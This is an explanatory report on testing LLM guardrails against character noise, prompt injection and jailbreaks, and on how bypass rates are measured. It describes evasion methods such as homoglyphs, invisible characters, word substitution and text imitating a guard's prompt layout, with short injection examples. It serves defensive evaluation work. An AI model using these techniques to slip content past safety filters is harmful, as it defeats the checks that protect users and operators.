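# Testing how well LLM guardrails withstand character noise, prompt injection and jailbreaks

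## What guardrails are and what they are tested against

A guardrail, or guard, is a filter outside a large language model that checks the text going into or coming out of the model and allows or blocks it. The protected model is the language model that receives whatever the guard lets through. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more broadly, as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Most current guards are machine-learning models, which can mistakenly let harmful text through or flag benign text (over-blocking).

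Developers also train the protected model itself to refuse harmful requests, so a guard is a second layer. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) point out in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, their report on a small guard for Russian and English, that a separate filter can be changed without retraining the model behind it. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) argue on theoretical grounds in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that some prompt always exists that draws the unwanted behaviour out of a safety-trained model, so external controls are also needed. Much the same doubt presumably applies to a guard that is itself a trained model.

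### Where a guard sits

An input guard checks the user's message before it reaches the protected model, and an output guard checks the reply before it reaches the user. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's first guard of that name, gives an example that shows why an application may want both. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The application puts the question in a template with a written safety policy and an instruction to assess the user's turn, then sends it to the guard. The guard returns "safe", and the question goes to the protected model, which replies with advice to steal one from a zoo. The application then sends both turns to the guard with an instruction to assess the model's turn. The guard returns "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning, which catches an exchange that an input guard alone would have let through.

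Inan and colleagues treat judging user prompts and judging model responses as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. Llama Guard does both with the same weights, and only the wording of the instruction changes. The model only returns a verdict. In the design that Oblakov and colleagues describe, the surrounding application then decides whether to block the text, refuse or rewrite.

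Agents, language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account, need a guard at a third point, the tool result. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes Meta's open-source guard framework using the example of a travel-planning agent that fetches a page of reviews. A small classifier, Prompt Guard 2, scans the page, and if it flags the page, the framework drops it from the agent's context. If the classifier misses something, a second guard, a larger language model called AlignmentCheck, compares each of the agent's actions with what the user originally wanted and halts the agent when the two diverge. AlignmentCheck receives the agent's reasoning and actions but no raw tool output, partly so that hostile text on a web page is less likely to steer the guard as well.

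A guard can check only the text that the application sends to it. Oblakov and colleagues therefore exclude an instruction in a retrieved document from their threat model if the guard does not see the document. A tester has to know which channels the deployment routes through the guard before counting a missed attack as the guard's failure.

### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose the operator of a museum's chat assistant forbids only cake recipes. Under that policy, a user who types "Give me a recipe for sponge cake" is making an undisguised harmful request. If the user instead asks for a scene from a play in which a baker reads her sponge recipe aloud, the request is a jailbreak, because it uses a fictional framing to get the same forbidden content past the assistant's refusal.

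Suppose the assistant is summarising a visitor's review, and the review tells any AI reader to end its summary with the word "banana". This is a prompt injection because the reviewer has no authority to instruct the assistant, even though adding the word breaches no policy. The injection is indirect because it arrives in a document. A user who types an instruction to set aside the operator's rules is attempting a direct injection.

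Published definitions do not match this division exactly. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) test injections and jailbreaks separately but acknowledge that the boundary between them can be ambiguous. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which introduced the first Prompt Guard, counts an explicit attempt to override the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) as a direct jailbreak and reserves "injection" for instructions in third-party data. Oblakov and colleagues classify attempts to override system instructions as prompt injection. The same sentence can therefore have different labels in two test sets, so a score for "jailbreak detection" means little unless the reader knows how the testers labelled the items.

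The division matters because a guard may be right to ignore two of the three. Prompt Guard 2 looks for attack techniques. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta's in-house test set for it measures only whether it detects jailbreak techniques, regardless of whether the content is harmful. By that standard, the open request for a sponge recipe is benign, and a guard should let it through. Llama Guard instead looks for content that breaches a policy. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard's training data contained no jailbreak attacks and that it may therefore answer "safe" when a harmful request is wrapped in a jailbreak template. Protect AI, a security company, states that version 2 of its injection detector is not trained on jailbreaks, so Hackett and colleagues left it out of their jailbreak tests.

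Developers sometimes narrow a guard's scope deliberately to fix a problem. The first Prompt Guard tried to catch any text that might divert an agent from its goal, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this produced too many false positives when the classifier didn't know the user's intent or the application's purpose. For example, "Forward this file to Anna" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user but an attack when it appears in a web page, and a classifier that reads only the sentence cannot tell the two apart. Version 2 therefore targets only explicit jailbreak phrasing, wherever it appears. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page still advertises detection of both injections and jailbreaks, so a tester relying on it might expect the guard to catch the banana sentence. Going by the narrower description in *LlamaFirewall*, it probably would not, more because of the guard's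 scope than any weakness in it.

### The main designs

The smallest guards are text classifiers. Developers make them by fine-tuning a compact pretrained language model, usually from the BERT family, on labelled attacks and benign prompts. BERT models encode text but do not generate it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. On an A100 graphics processor, the 86-million-parameter version classifies 512 tokens in about 92 milliseconds, and the 22-million-parameter version takes about 19. Neither can read more than 512 tokens at once, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Such a guard learns its policy from its training data, so an operator who wants a different policy has to fine-tune it again.

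Other guards work in two steps. An embedding model converts the prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and a conventional classifier then uses the numbers to label the prompt. Galinkin and Sablotny, both at NVIDIA, trained several such pairs on a pool of 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them known jailbreaks. Their best combination fed 768-number embeddings to a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. A simpler variant, which stores known prompts as embeddings and labels a new prompt according to the stored ones most similar to it, did somewhat worse in their tests. NVIDIA's NemoGuard JailbreakDetect uses the random-forest design.

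Generative guards are language models that write their verdict. Llama Guard is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 whose input includes the policy, written as numbered categories with descriptions. To make the model judge by the categories it is given, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the policy in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". However, they trained on only six harm categories, and later guards take the idea further. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a reasoning model built to interpret whatever policy a developer supplies at the time of use. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents whose rule labels have no fixed meaning and refer only to the policy supplied with the case.

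That flexibility has drawbacks. *LPG* (2026) notes that a policy-reading guard must find the clauses that apply in what may be a long document, and that writing out the reasoning is slow. Accuracy also varies with the test. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard reached 89.3% on one set of user-defined policies and 71.8% on another. Generative guards need not be slow, however. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has 0.6 billion parameters and writes a single token, took a median of 14.3 milliseconds in its developers' comparison, against 152.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Nobody outside the team has reproduced that comparison, and the timings depend heavily on the serving set-up.

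| Guard | Design | What it looks for | What it returns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Fine-tuned classifier | Explicit attack phrasing in prompts and tool results | "Benign" or "malicious", with a probability | Meta |
| Protect AI v2 | Fine-tuned classifier, 184 million parameters | Prompt injection | Label and confidence | Hackett and colleagues |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Hosted classifier | Jailbreaks and injections | Label only | Hackett and colleagues |
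| NemoGuard JailbreakDetect | Random forest over embeddings | Jailbreaks | True or false, and a score from −1 to 1 | NVIDIA's *Getting Started with JailbreakDetect* |
| Llama Guard | Generative, 7 billion parameters | Content that breaches the policy in its prompt | "Safe" or "unsafe", plus categories | Inan and colleagues |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Generative, 0.6 billion parameters | Harmful content and attacks | "Safe" or "unsafe" in one token | Oblakov and colleagues |
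| gpt-oss-safeguard | Generative, 20 or 120 billion parameters | Whatever the developer's policy forbids | A classification under that policy | OpenAI |

### From a score to a decision

Nearly every label comes from a score s(x) that the guard computes for a text x. The application flags the text when s(x) is at or above a threshold t. Raising t lowers the false positive rate (FPR, the share of benign items that the guard flags) and raises the false negative rate (FNR, the share of harmful items that it lets through). A published error rate therefore applies to the guard at only one threshold.

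Guards use different scoring scales. NVIDIA puts the line between safe and unsafe at zero, and a request for help with a four-day holiday at Cape Hatteras scores about −0.99, well on the safe side. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2 as returning only labels, but its sample code prints a score between 0 and 1, with 0.001 for "Hello, world!". Llama Guard's score is the probability it assigns to the first token of its answer. HiveTraceGuard-Pro outputs whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" has the higher raw score, which for two options is the same as a probability threshold of 0.5. Where a tool scores each harm category separately, Inan and colleagues take the highest score as the overall one.

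A detector with a high threshold can still raise many false alarms. Galinkin and Sablotny set thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 for two public detectors, which still flagged 67% and 72% of the benign prompts in their test set. Their own random forest flagged only 0.9% but missed 22% of the jailbreaks. These results call for some caution because the test set came from the same pool as their training data, and the two public detectors were injection detectors being tested on jailbreaks.

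Chennabasappa and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the threshold matters. On Meta's private English test set, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the 86-million-parameter version 2 had 0.980. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so the old model was marginally better by this measure. But when the team set each model's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, the old model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one caught 97.5%. The old model must have scored a small group of benign prompts higher than most attacks. Such a group barely lowers AUC, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to set the threshold above those scores and therefore misses most attacks.

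The same team also chose thresholds by their effect on the application. In a test of agents, they tuned each detector until its false alarms lowered the agent's task performance by 3%, then compared how many attacks got through. This works only when the guard exposes a score. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, so outside testers can't adjust the threshold Microsoft chose.

### Characters, Unicode and tokens

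Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number, called a code point, to each character in nearly all the world's scripts. The Latin letter "a" has code point 97. The Cyrillic letter that looks identical on most screens has code point 1072, so to a program the two are as different as "a" and "q". Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs. Unicode also contains invisible characters, including some that control spacing or text direction, and it offers more than one way to write certain letters. For example, "é" can be a single code point or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent.

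Language models, including those used as guards, process text as tokens rather than as code points. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. A common word is often one token, but replacing a letter with a homoglyph or inserting an invisible character may make the tokenizer split the word into several fragments that are rare in the guard's training data. The word still looks the same to a reader, and a capable protected model can often still recover its meaning.

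Character noise means changes to a text's characters, accidental or deliberate, that leave the meaning recoverable. It includes typing errors and stray accents as well as attacks. Hackett and colleagues list twelve deliberate types, using the word "Hello" as an example. Some are visible, such as digits in place of letters, spaces between letters and upside-down text. Others, such as zero-width characters, leave the word looking unchanged.

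### Evading text classifiers before language models

People were evading text filters long before LLM guardrails existed. Galinkin and Sablotny trace the use of machine learning to evade filters to at least 2008, when attackers optimised the body of a message to get past naive Bayes spam filters, which score an email by its words. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups automated the search for changes that fool a classifier. The methods Hackett and colleagues list include altering characters in the words that most affect its verdict, introducing spelling mistakes, and swapping in words of similar meaning. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues released *Bad Characters*, which focused on changes a human reader does not notice: invisible characters, homoglyphs, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. Their targets included toxicity classifiers, which websites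 use to catch abusive comments.

Guards for language models use the same technology as earlier text classifiers and share their weakness to evasion. Inan and colleagues considered reusing the tools that moderate online comments but rejected them because they could not tell a user's turn from a model's and enforced one fixed policy. Protect AI released its first injection detector in November 2023, Meta released Llama Guard that December, and Prompt Guard came out in 2024. By 2025 Hackett and colleagues were testing six guards against their twelve character changes and eight of the older classifier-evasion methods. They counted an attack as successful if the guard labelled it benign after it was altered.

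## Deciding what counts as a bypass and counting it

Hackett and colleagues counted a bypass whenever the guard labeled an altered text benign. Other researchers count only items that the guard caught before anyone altered them, or only attacks after which the protected model does something harmful. The choice can change a result a great deal. One attack that scores 11.54% under the first rule may have evaded the guard on as few as 1.4% of the items it originally caught. Testers therefore have to decide what the attacker knows, which items go into the denominator and which outcome counts, and publish those decisions with the result.

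### What the attacker knows and how often they may try

Hackett and colleagues call a guard a black-box target if it returns only a label or blocks the request, and a white-box target if it also returns a confidence score. Elsewhere, "white-box" usually means that the attacker has access to the model's weights. Scores help an attacker who changes a text one word at a time, because they show whether each change moved the text towards the threshold, while a label changes only when the text crosses it. The team also assumed that attackers could query a hosted guard without limit, which a provider could prevent by capping requests.

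Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tests an attack that adds text imitating the layout of the guard's prompt, so that the guard judges a harmless sentence instead of the harmful request. He first measures the attack with an attacker who controls the submitted text but cannot see the guard's scores. When he tests a guard retrained to resist the attack, the attacker has its weights, training recipe and scores. A guard with a low miss rate against the first attacker may still miss many attacks from the second.

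An attack can also adapt to a component other than the guard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests six guards on a simulated household robot. One of its attacks rewrites the instruction over ten rounds, using feedback from the model that plans the robot's actions. Because the attack never adjusts to the guard, the results may overstate how well the guards withstand attack.

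If the attacker gets several attempts, the tester has to say whether the bypass rate is per attempt or per item. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts will succeed at least once on about 65% of items. Kanwat added ordinary, harmless text to each of 50 harmful requests. The first addition got 28% of the requests past an undefended guard, and trying up to 300 additions per request got 70% past it.

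Choosing the best attack after seeing the results raises the reported bypass rate in a similar way. Kanwat ran 52 variants of his attack on each of five guards and reports the strongest for each, along with one variant he chose beforehand. On Google's ShieldGemma 2B, the bypass rate was 100% for the strongest variant and 73.6% for the one chosen beforehand. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by choosing each attack's settings on about 15 development prompts, which they then exclude from scoring.

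### Four rates and one ambiguous name

Suppose a tester runs N harmful items through a guard twice, once clean and once attacked. Each item falls into one of four groups:

| | Flagged when attacked | Let through when attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged clean** | a | b |
| **Let through clean** | c | d |

The rates follow from these counts, plus a separate set of benign items for the FPR:

- FNR on clean text = (c + d) / N
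- Miss rate under attack = (b + d) / N
- Bypass rate = b / (a + b)
- FPR = benign items flagged / all benign items

Group c contains the attacks that backfired, where the guard missed the plain request but flagged the altered one. Because of this group, the two miss rates alone aren't enough to calculate the bypass rate. Their difference is the net change, (b − c) / N, and the same net change can come from one prompt switching or from nine switching one way and eight the other. A tester who saves both verdicts for every item can report all four groups.

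The FPR has to be reported alongside the other metrics, because a guard that flags everything has a bypass rate of zero. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a guard that grades prompts on a numerical scale, reports that another guard, QGuard, let through none of the attacks tested but flagged nearly 100% of benign prompts.

Researchers use the phrase "attack success rate" for several different quantities. They also use "bypass rate" for more than one.

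| Source | Name in the paper | What counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackett and colleagues | Attack success rate | The guard labels the altered item benign | All altered items |
| Kanwat | Bypass rate | The guard clears the attacked item | Attacked items that the guard flagged clean |
| Wang and colleagues | Bypass rate | The guard never intervenes | All unsafe episodes |
| Wang and colleagues | Hazard success rate | The harm happens in the simulator | All unsafe episodes |
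| Zhang and colleagues | Pass guardrail rate | The guard lets the attack through | All attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attack success rate | The attack gets past both guard and model | All attacks |
| Maple and colleagues | Attack success rate | The model's response breaks a safety standard | All responses to attacked prompts |

Only Kanwat's figure is a bypass rate as defined here. The first, third and fifth rows show miss rates under attack, and the other three measure harmful outcomes.

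### A worked example: Azure Prompt Shield

Hackett and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield on 78 jailbreak prompts. They published percentages without the underlying counts, so the counts, bounds and intervals below were calculated from those percentages for this report.

The guard caught 70 of the 78 clean prompts (89.74%) and missed 8. TextFooler, an attack that replaces influential words with words of similar meaning, has an attack success rate of 11.54%, or 9 of 78, which is one more than the guard missed without the attack.

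The bypass rate could still be higher than that suggests. If the 8 prompts that the guard missed in their original form also got through after alteration, the attack defeated 1 of 70 detections, or 1.4%. If the guard flagged all 8 after alteration, the attack defeated 9 of 70, or 12.9%. It is impossible to tell from the published figures which rate is closer to the truth, but the lower one seems more plausible because swapping a few words would rarely make a guard flag a prompt it had missed.

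With so few prompts, relative gains can also look impressive. In a further experiment, the team identified the influential words using another guard that does return scores, then used them to attack Azure. The success rate of TextBugger, another of their attacks, rose from 11.54% to 15.38%, an increase of three prompts that the paper lists as a gain of 33.33%.

The evidence of bypasses is much stronger for character noise than for TextFooler, where the data do not show that more than one of Azure's detections was defeated. Averaged over twelve types of noise, Azure's attack success rate was 60.15%, or about 47 of the 78 prompts. Even if those 47 include all 8 that the guard missed before noise was added, about 39 of the 70 it had caught got through, a bypass rate of roughly 56%. If they include none of the 8, the rate is about 67%.

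### How precise a rate is

Nine of 78 is a small count, and a different sample of similar prompts could easily have given six or thirteen. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval suits bypass counts because it still works when the rate is near 0% or 100%. For an observed proportion p of n items, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 of 78 the interval runs from 6.2% to 20.5%. For Azure's 8 clean misses it runs from 5.3% to 19.0%, so the two overlap almost entirely.

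Checking whether the intervals overlap is only a rough test here, because both rates come from the same 78 prompts. A better test compares b with c, the numbers of prompts that switched in each direction. If no prompts switch back, at least six must switch in the attacker's favour for the change to be statistically significant in an exact two-sided test at the 5% level.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when p is 0 or 1, and such results are common in guard tests. One of Kanwat's experiments used 75 requests that the guard flagged in their unaltered form. He gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 5% for a control that got none of them through and 95% to 100% for an attack that got all 75 through.

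Kanwat needed another method for his larger benchmark because he ran each attack variant three times on every item, with different wording, and three attempts on the same request are not independent. He used a two-level bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of items, then a new sample of attempts for each item, and records how much the rate varies. Like the textbook interval, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty when every attempt succeeds, because every new sample also gives 100%. His interval for the strongest attack on ShieldGemma is therefore "100 to 100", whereas a Wilson interval on the 168 items involved would start at about 97.8%.

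Intervals of this kind don't account for how the tester found the items. The 78 jailbreaks came from a single public repository, and if many share a template, the effective sample is smaller than 78.

### Mismatched and selective denominators

The Azure calculation works because the clean and attacked rates for jailbreaks cover the same 78 prompts. This doesn't appear to be true of the prompt injection rates. Hackett and colleagues started with 650 adversarial items and removed the jailbreaks, which left 476 injections. Their clean detection rates for all five guards correspond to whole numbers of items out of 650, not 476, while their attack rates for Azure correspond to whole numbers out of 476. They seem to have measured the clean rates before removing the jailbreaks.

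Subtracting one rate from the other could therefore mislead. Azure missed 41.08% of the clean items, or 267 of 650. Its clean FNR on the remaining 476 could be between 19.5% and 56.1%, depending on how many of those 267 were among the 174 removed. BAE, another word-level attack, has a success rate of 63.03% on the 476, so it may have added between 7 and 43 percentage points.

Even so, the clean rates matter, because two detectors can have similar attack success rates for different reasons. On prompt injections with character noise, Protect AI's first detector had an average attack success rate of 77.32% and Meta's first Prompt Guard had 70.44%. Prompt Guard had missed only 1 of the 650 clean items, so nearly all of its failures came from the noise. Protect AI's detector had already missed 401 of the clean items, including at least 227, or almost half, of the 476 to which the team then added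 noise.

A bypass rate avoids giving the attack credit for such failures, but on its own it can make the guard seem more effective before the attack than it was. Kanwat ran 600 harmful items from six public sources through ShieldGemma 2B, which flagged 168 of them. His strongest attack got all 168 past the guard, a bypass rate of 100%. That rate covers only 28% of the harmful items, because ShieldGemma missed the other 72% with no attack.

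In Kanwat's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 0.6B flagged 536 of the 600 clean items, and the strongest attack got 93.4% of those through. That bypass rate is slightly lower than ShieldGemma's, but Qwen3Guard lost about 500 detections to the attack, while ShieldGemma lost 168. Its FPR was also about ten times as high, 27.8% against 2.8%. Kanwat ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe, so part of its better detection comes from flagging more text overall.

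The rule for deciding what the guard "flagged" affects the denominator too. For a guard called Shieldstral, Kanwat reports four headline bypass rates:

| Bypass rate | Items in the denominator | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 requests that scored above 0.9 clean | One fixed wording |
| 70.9% | 300 items that scored at least 0.5 clean | Similar layout, varied wording |
| 99.2% | The same 300 items | Strongest of 52 variants, chosen afterwards |
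| 75.0% | 297 items that scored at least 0.5 clean | Variants and wording kept out of a defence's training data |

All four are correct, and he sets them side by side so readers can see the differences. "Shieldstral's bypass rate" would have no clear meaning if a paper quoted it without the other two columns.

Comparing two guards is difficult because each has its own set of flagged items. A guard could look worse merely because it flagged a few difficult items that the other did not. Kanwat therefore compares the retrained versions of Shieldstral on the items they all flagged. One version had a bypass rate of 0.9% on the 297 items it flagged and 0.5% on the 290 shared items.

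### A missed prompt and a harmful result

An attack that a guard labels benign can still fail, because the protected model may not process the altered text correctly, or may process it correctly and refuse. Hackett and colleagues' success rates measure only whether attacks got past the guard. They acknowledge that their alterations may weaken the original prompts and that they did not measure this rigorously.

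Altering a request can also change its meaning. In one published example of a successful evasion, the attack replaced "sensitive" with "specific" in a request for information about a patient. The new request is more innocent, so a guard may be right to pass it. Testers should therefore check that the altered items, or at least a sample of them, are still harmful before counting them as misses.

Zhang and colleagues measured both stages. They placed each guard in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ran six kinds of jailbreak, and recorded how many attacks the guard let through and how many ended in a harmful response. Wang and colleagues made similar measurements for robots. They gave an agent in a household simulator 300 unsafe instructions, disguised by five kinds of attack, and recorded how often the guard failed to intervene and how often the harm, such as a fire, occurred. The table gives averages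 over the attacks, and the robot results use GPT-4o as the planner.

| Study | Guard | Attacks the guard let through | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None | – | 9.98% |
| | Llama Guard, on inputs | 70.05% | 9.20% |
| | Prompt Guard | 40.67% | 2.74% |
| | WildGuard, on inputs | 39.02% | 6.25% |
| | SelfGrader | 2.51% | 0.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | None | – | 47.74% |
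| | AgentSpec | 80.47% | 35.55% |
| | RoboGuard | 82.05% | 23.85% |
| | RoboSafe | 7.24% | 5.75% |

In the language-model test, only about one attack in ten ended in a harmful response even with no guard. Llama Guard let through 70% of the attacks and lowered the harmful-response rate by less than a percentage point, to 9.20%, so that figure mostly reflects the protected model's own resistance. In front of a more compliant model, the same guard would presumably let through the same share of attacks (second-to-last column), but far more of them would end in harmful responses (last column).

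The harm a guard allows can depend as much on which attacks it misses as on how many. Prompt Guard and WildGuard let through almost equal shares of the attacks, yet more than twice as many led to harmful answers with WildGuard. Prompt Guard missed all 315 jailbreaks written in Bengali, but the model gave harmful answers to only 4.44% of them. Prompt Guard stopped all 600 queries from a multi-turn attack that succeeded 22.66% of the time with no guard, while WildGuard let through 96% of them.

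The guard-level measure makes little sense for output guards. WildGuard let through 94.18% of the model's replies when the team moved it to the output side, but that rate doesn't show that it failed almost completely. If about 90% of the replies were harmless, a perfect output guard would also let through about 90%. A tester should score an output guard only on harmful replies.

In the robot tests, RoboGuard and AgentSpec let through about the same share of attacks, but RoboGuard's hazard success rate is about 12 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replanning, in which the guard sends a risky plan back to the planner for a safer version. This explanation does not fit well with their definition of a bypass as an episode in which the guard never intervenes, because a guard that asks for a new plan has surely intervened. They may be counting an episode as a bypass whenever some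 plan eventually passes. If so, RoboGuard's 82% bypass rate overstates how often it failed to detect a threat.

Harm can also occur in episodes where the guard intervenes. Under one attack, RoboSafe had a bypass rate of 4.01% and a hazard success rate of 4.35%, so the guard must have intervened in at least one harmful episode. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, so the robot may already have carried out part of the plan when the guard intervenes.

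RoboSafe's figures were low, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.33% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guard. The robot's limited ability also lowers the hazard figures. An agent that fails a third of ordinary tasks will also fail at some harmful ones, so a more capable robot with the same guard could do more damage. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, harm occurred in 41.91% of unguarded episodes, and RoboSafe's bypass rate rose to 22.54% and its hazard success rate to 15.07%.

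Studies also differ in what they count as a "harmful response". Some count any reply without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require a reply that achieves the harmful aim. A vague, useless answer would count under the first definition but not the last. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published attack success rates, and they give the lack of a standard definition as one reason.

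### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark applies the same clean-and-attacked comparison to language models. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, first in plain form and then disguised by jailbreak techniques. They implemented twelve attacks but scored only eleven, because their automated judges could not handle the twelfth. Each attack is a single message, and the attacker cannot adapt it to the model's replies.

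The judges score every response from 0 to 2 on two scales: whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and whether it gives the user material help with it. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a reply that condemns the act but gives usable instructions is unsafe. The privacy and sexual content categories use only the second scale.

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% on the disguised ones. The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is the percentage of responses that are safe on plain prompts minus the percentage that are safe on disguised prompts, which is 7.57 points here. The same subtraction for a guard would give (b − c) / N, the net change described above. For Azure and TextFooler, it would be 1 in 78, or 1.3 points.

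The gap varied widely between models. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. The overall gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5, the previous scored version of the benchmark, but the models, prompts, attacks and judges have all changed, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as an improvement in safety.

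The team selected the seeds partly by how models responded to them, so the plain-prompt rate does not measure how safe the models are in general. They tried about 12,000 prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then ranked the kept prompts by how many models had answered safely, and human reviewers chose from the top 75 in each category. Most models refuse the resulting prompts but some do not, so an attack has room to raise the rate of unsafe responses.

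The results by hazard are based on few responses. The rate for violent crime rose the most, from 1.56% to 16.67%, but the lower figure represents only three of the 192 plain responses in that category. MLCommons does not publish results for each model within each hazard category, partly because it cannot yet give margins of error that account for the judges' mistakes.

### Negative gaps and unreliable judges

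Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative resilience gaps, meaning they gave unsafe responses to the disguised prompts less often than to the plain ones. In the notation above, c was larger than b.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A model may recognise the signs of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the request is, in which case it might also refuse a harmless request in the same disguise. It may fail to decode the disguised text and answer harmlessly by accident. Or the judge may fail to decode the model's answer and mark an unsafe answer as safe. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to anyone using the models, because a model that is safe only because it cannot read the disguise may become less safe as it becomes more capable.

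The judges make enough mistakes to affect the results. Compared with human labels, they marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. The human labels are also uncertain. Of the 859 responses, nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on the team's reliability measure), but only one reviewer labelled each of the rest.

These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark. Suppose the true share of unsafe responses is p, the judges pass a share m of the unsafe ones, and they wrongly mark a share f of the safe ones. The measured unsafe rate is then

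p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With m at 0.164 and f at 0.379, the measured rate would be at least 37.9%, even if every response were safe. The actual measured rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The human-labelled sample probably contained more hard cases than the benchmark as a whole, where many responses are presumably plain refusals that a judge can easily recognise. This means nobody knows the judges' error rate on the benchmark itself or can correct the published figures for it.

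If the judges make errors at the same rates on plain and disguised prompts, the measured resilience gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f), so the errors make the gap look smaller. If the judges do worse on disguised prompts, as Maple and colleagues think likely, their errors could enlarge the measured gap, shrink it or turn it negative.

Version 1.0 tests models, not separate guards, so none of its figures is a guard's miss rate or bypass rate. The method would also work on a model with guards around it, and Maple and colleagues expect such systems to do better, but it would give only one rate for the whole system. To measure the guard's contribution, a tester would have to run the same attacks with and without it and record the guard's verdict on each one.

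## How character noise affects guards

Character noise defeated more than half of Azure Prompt Shield's jailbreak detections, while TextFooler's word substitutions may have defeated only one detection. TextFooler replaces words with other ordinary words, whereas character noise can alter almost every token in a text, so a small classifier may recognise little of it.

### What happens to an altered word

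Tokenizers build their vocabularies largely from frequency. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) names byte-pair encoding as one of the dominant methods for large language models. This method starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, so common words need few tokens. A lookalike or invisible character inside a word such as "banana" blocks those merges, and the tokenizer splits the word into shorter pieces.

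In an extreme example from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) added an invisible character after every visible one to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. The word "the" became six tokens, half of them noise. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes the same effect for disguised prompts in general, which tokenizers split into many more, shorter tokens than normal text. A tester can measure how badly a kind of noise breaks up a text by comparing the number of characters per token before and after adding it.

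Sometimes the noise merges with the text instead of splitting it. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter after each character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 95% without the added letters. The tokenizer had joined the added letters to their neighbours, producing misleading tokens. The unusually large drop disappeared when the team forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate.

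Rare tokens also mislead small classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tests a detector of AI-written text that uses RoBERTa, a model from the same family as many small guards. The detector caught every clean text, but it missed 13% of texts when lookalikes replaced 5% of the characters, 32% at a 10% replacement rate and 41% at 20%. Higher rates did not increase the share further. The paper attributes the misses to lookalikes turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones that the detector's learned statistics do not cover. A guard detects different things in a text, so its miss rate may rise differently, but a tester should try several amounts of each kind of noise.

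Noise can change a model's internal activations even when a word keeps the same number of tokens. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) examined probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations instead of its text. A probe isn't strictly a guard, because it works inside the protected model, but its results are relevant because a typo can alter the representation that any classifier has to work with. Single-key typos that left the token count unchanged rotated the activation vector at the position of the typo by 43° to 56° on average. By comparison, the vectors at the ends of two different prompts were about 35° apart in one of the models. The rotation faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

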